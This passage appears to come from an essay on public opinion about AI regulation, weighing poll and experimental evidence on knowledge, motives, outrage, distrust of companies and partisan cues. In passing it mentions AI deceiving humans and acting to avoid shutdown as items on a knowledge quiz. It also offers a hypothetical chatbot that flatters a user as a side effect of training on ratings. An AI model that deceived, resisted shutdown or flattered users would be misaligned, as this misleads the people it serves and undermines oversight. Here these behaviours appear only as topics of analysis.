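People who knew more about what AI can already do were more cautious about it. But the list of abilities used to score their knowledge included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down, and anyone who said AI could already do these things scored a point for each. Someone who feared AI for other reasons might well have guessed that it could deceive people, and scored higher as a result. The link could therefore exist because fear raised people's scores, rather than because knowledge made them cautious.

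High scorers also reacted more strongly to almost everything they read about. Knowledge was linked to stronger views about AI in general, with little sign of a special link to worries about its goals. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to call harmful goals a good reason not to develop expert-level AI (72% against 56%), but the gap for mass unemployment was nearly as large (67% against 53%). They were also more enthusiastic about curing diseases (91% against 68%). Some low scorers may have been unsure or uninterested, and so chosen fewer strong answers of any kind.

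The result was nearly the opposite for self-rated knowledge. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of people with low scores. Many of these self-declared experts may work in the industry or enjoy using its products, so their interests could explain their views just as well as their knowledge does.

The public Searchlight dataset could provide another test, because it contains the same people's answers about how chatbots work and about regulation. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, which would show whether people who know that a chatbot predicts words want more regulation than people who think it looks up answers. Knowing that a chatbot predicts words is still not a belief about what it is for, however. MITRE's survey asked about both regulation and AI's primary purpose, but many people could reasonably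 think that AI exists to help consumers and still want it regulated, as they might with medicine.

### Does it matter whether anyone meant it?

Beliefs about motives could affect how angry people are, and anger can lead people to protest for something they would otherwise only prefer. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues studied reactions to sex discrimination in hiring. Although the rejected applicant lost the job either way, people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they were less inclined to think that the algorithm was prejudiced.

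This finding suggests that teaching people about AI could weaken their demand for better systems. Suppose a user thinks a company told its chatbot to flatter her, and she angrily writes to her senator. Then she learns, correctly, that the flattery was a side effect of training on people's ratings. She may lose interest because she no longer sees a villain, or she may stay angry with the company for not testing its product, depending on whether she thinks negligence is as bad as intent. Outrage over discrimination also differs from support for a safety law, which a person can give without being angry.

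In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi randomly showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about present harms. But being concerned is not the same as supporting regulation, and a headline about catastrophe can frighten people without explaining how a system acquires its goals. To isolate the effect of beliefs about goals, researchers would have to describe the same harm to everyone and vary only whether they say it happened because the company wanted it, because the company chose a bad training target, or because the system learned something nobody intended.

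### Distrust and political cues

A simpler explanation is that people want AI regulated because they distrust the companies that make it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can distrust these companies without having any beliefs about how machine learning works, and their distrust would explain why jobs, privacy and power come up so often.

Part of this explanation is itself a belief about aims, namely that AI companies want power at people's expense, so such beliefs play some part in public demand. But we lack evidence that people also have beliefs about training targets or learned goals that affect what they want. Distrust may also have led some people to say yes when CBS News asked whether AI companies want power.

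Distrust of companies also can't fully explain why people want AI rules, because people distrust the government too. The Next Web reports that 59% of Pew's respondents did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% did not trust the government to regulate it. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that two-thirds were doubtful in May. People who want rules from a government they expect to fail may see no better option, or they may be telling pollsters what should happen rather than what they expect to happen.

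The other rival explanation is that people follow politicians and other public figures. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so, which widened the gap from 5 points to 22. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and that President Trump had pushed back, citing competition with China. Republicans may have followed him. But the two polls used different samples and questions, so some of the change may not be real.

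Support for regulation seems less partisan than opinions about speed. In the latest Rutgers survey, 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted AI strictly regulated, even though Republicans had become the more confident party about AI. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of both parties thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. If people were only repeating what their party's leaders say about AI, the parties would probably differ more on both questions. But this agreement doesn't explain why people want these rules, since Democrats and Republicans could both want them because they distrust the same companies, fear for the same jobs or have seen the same films.
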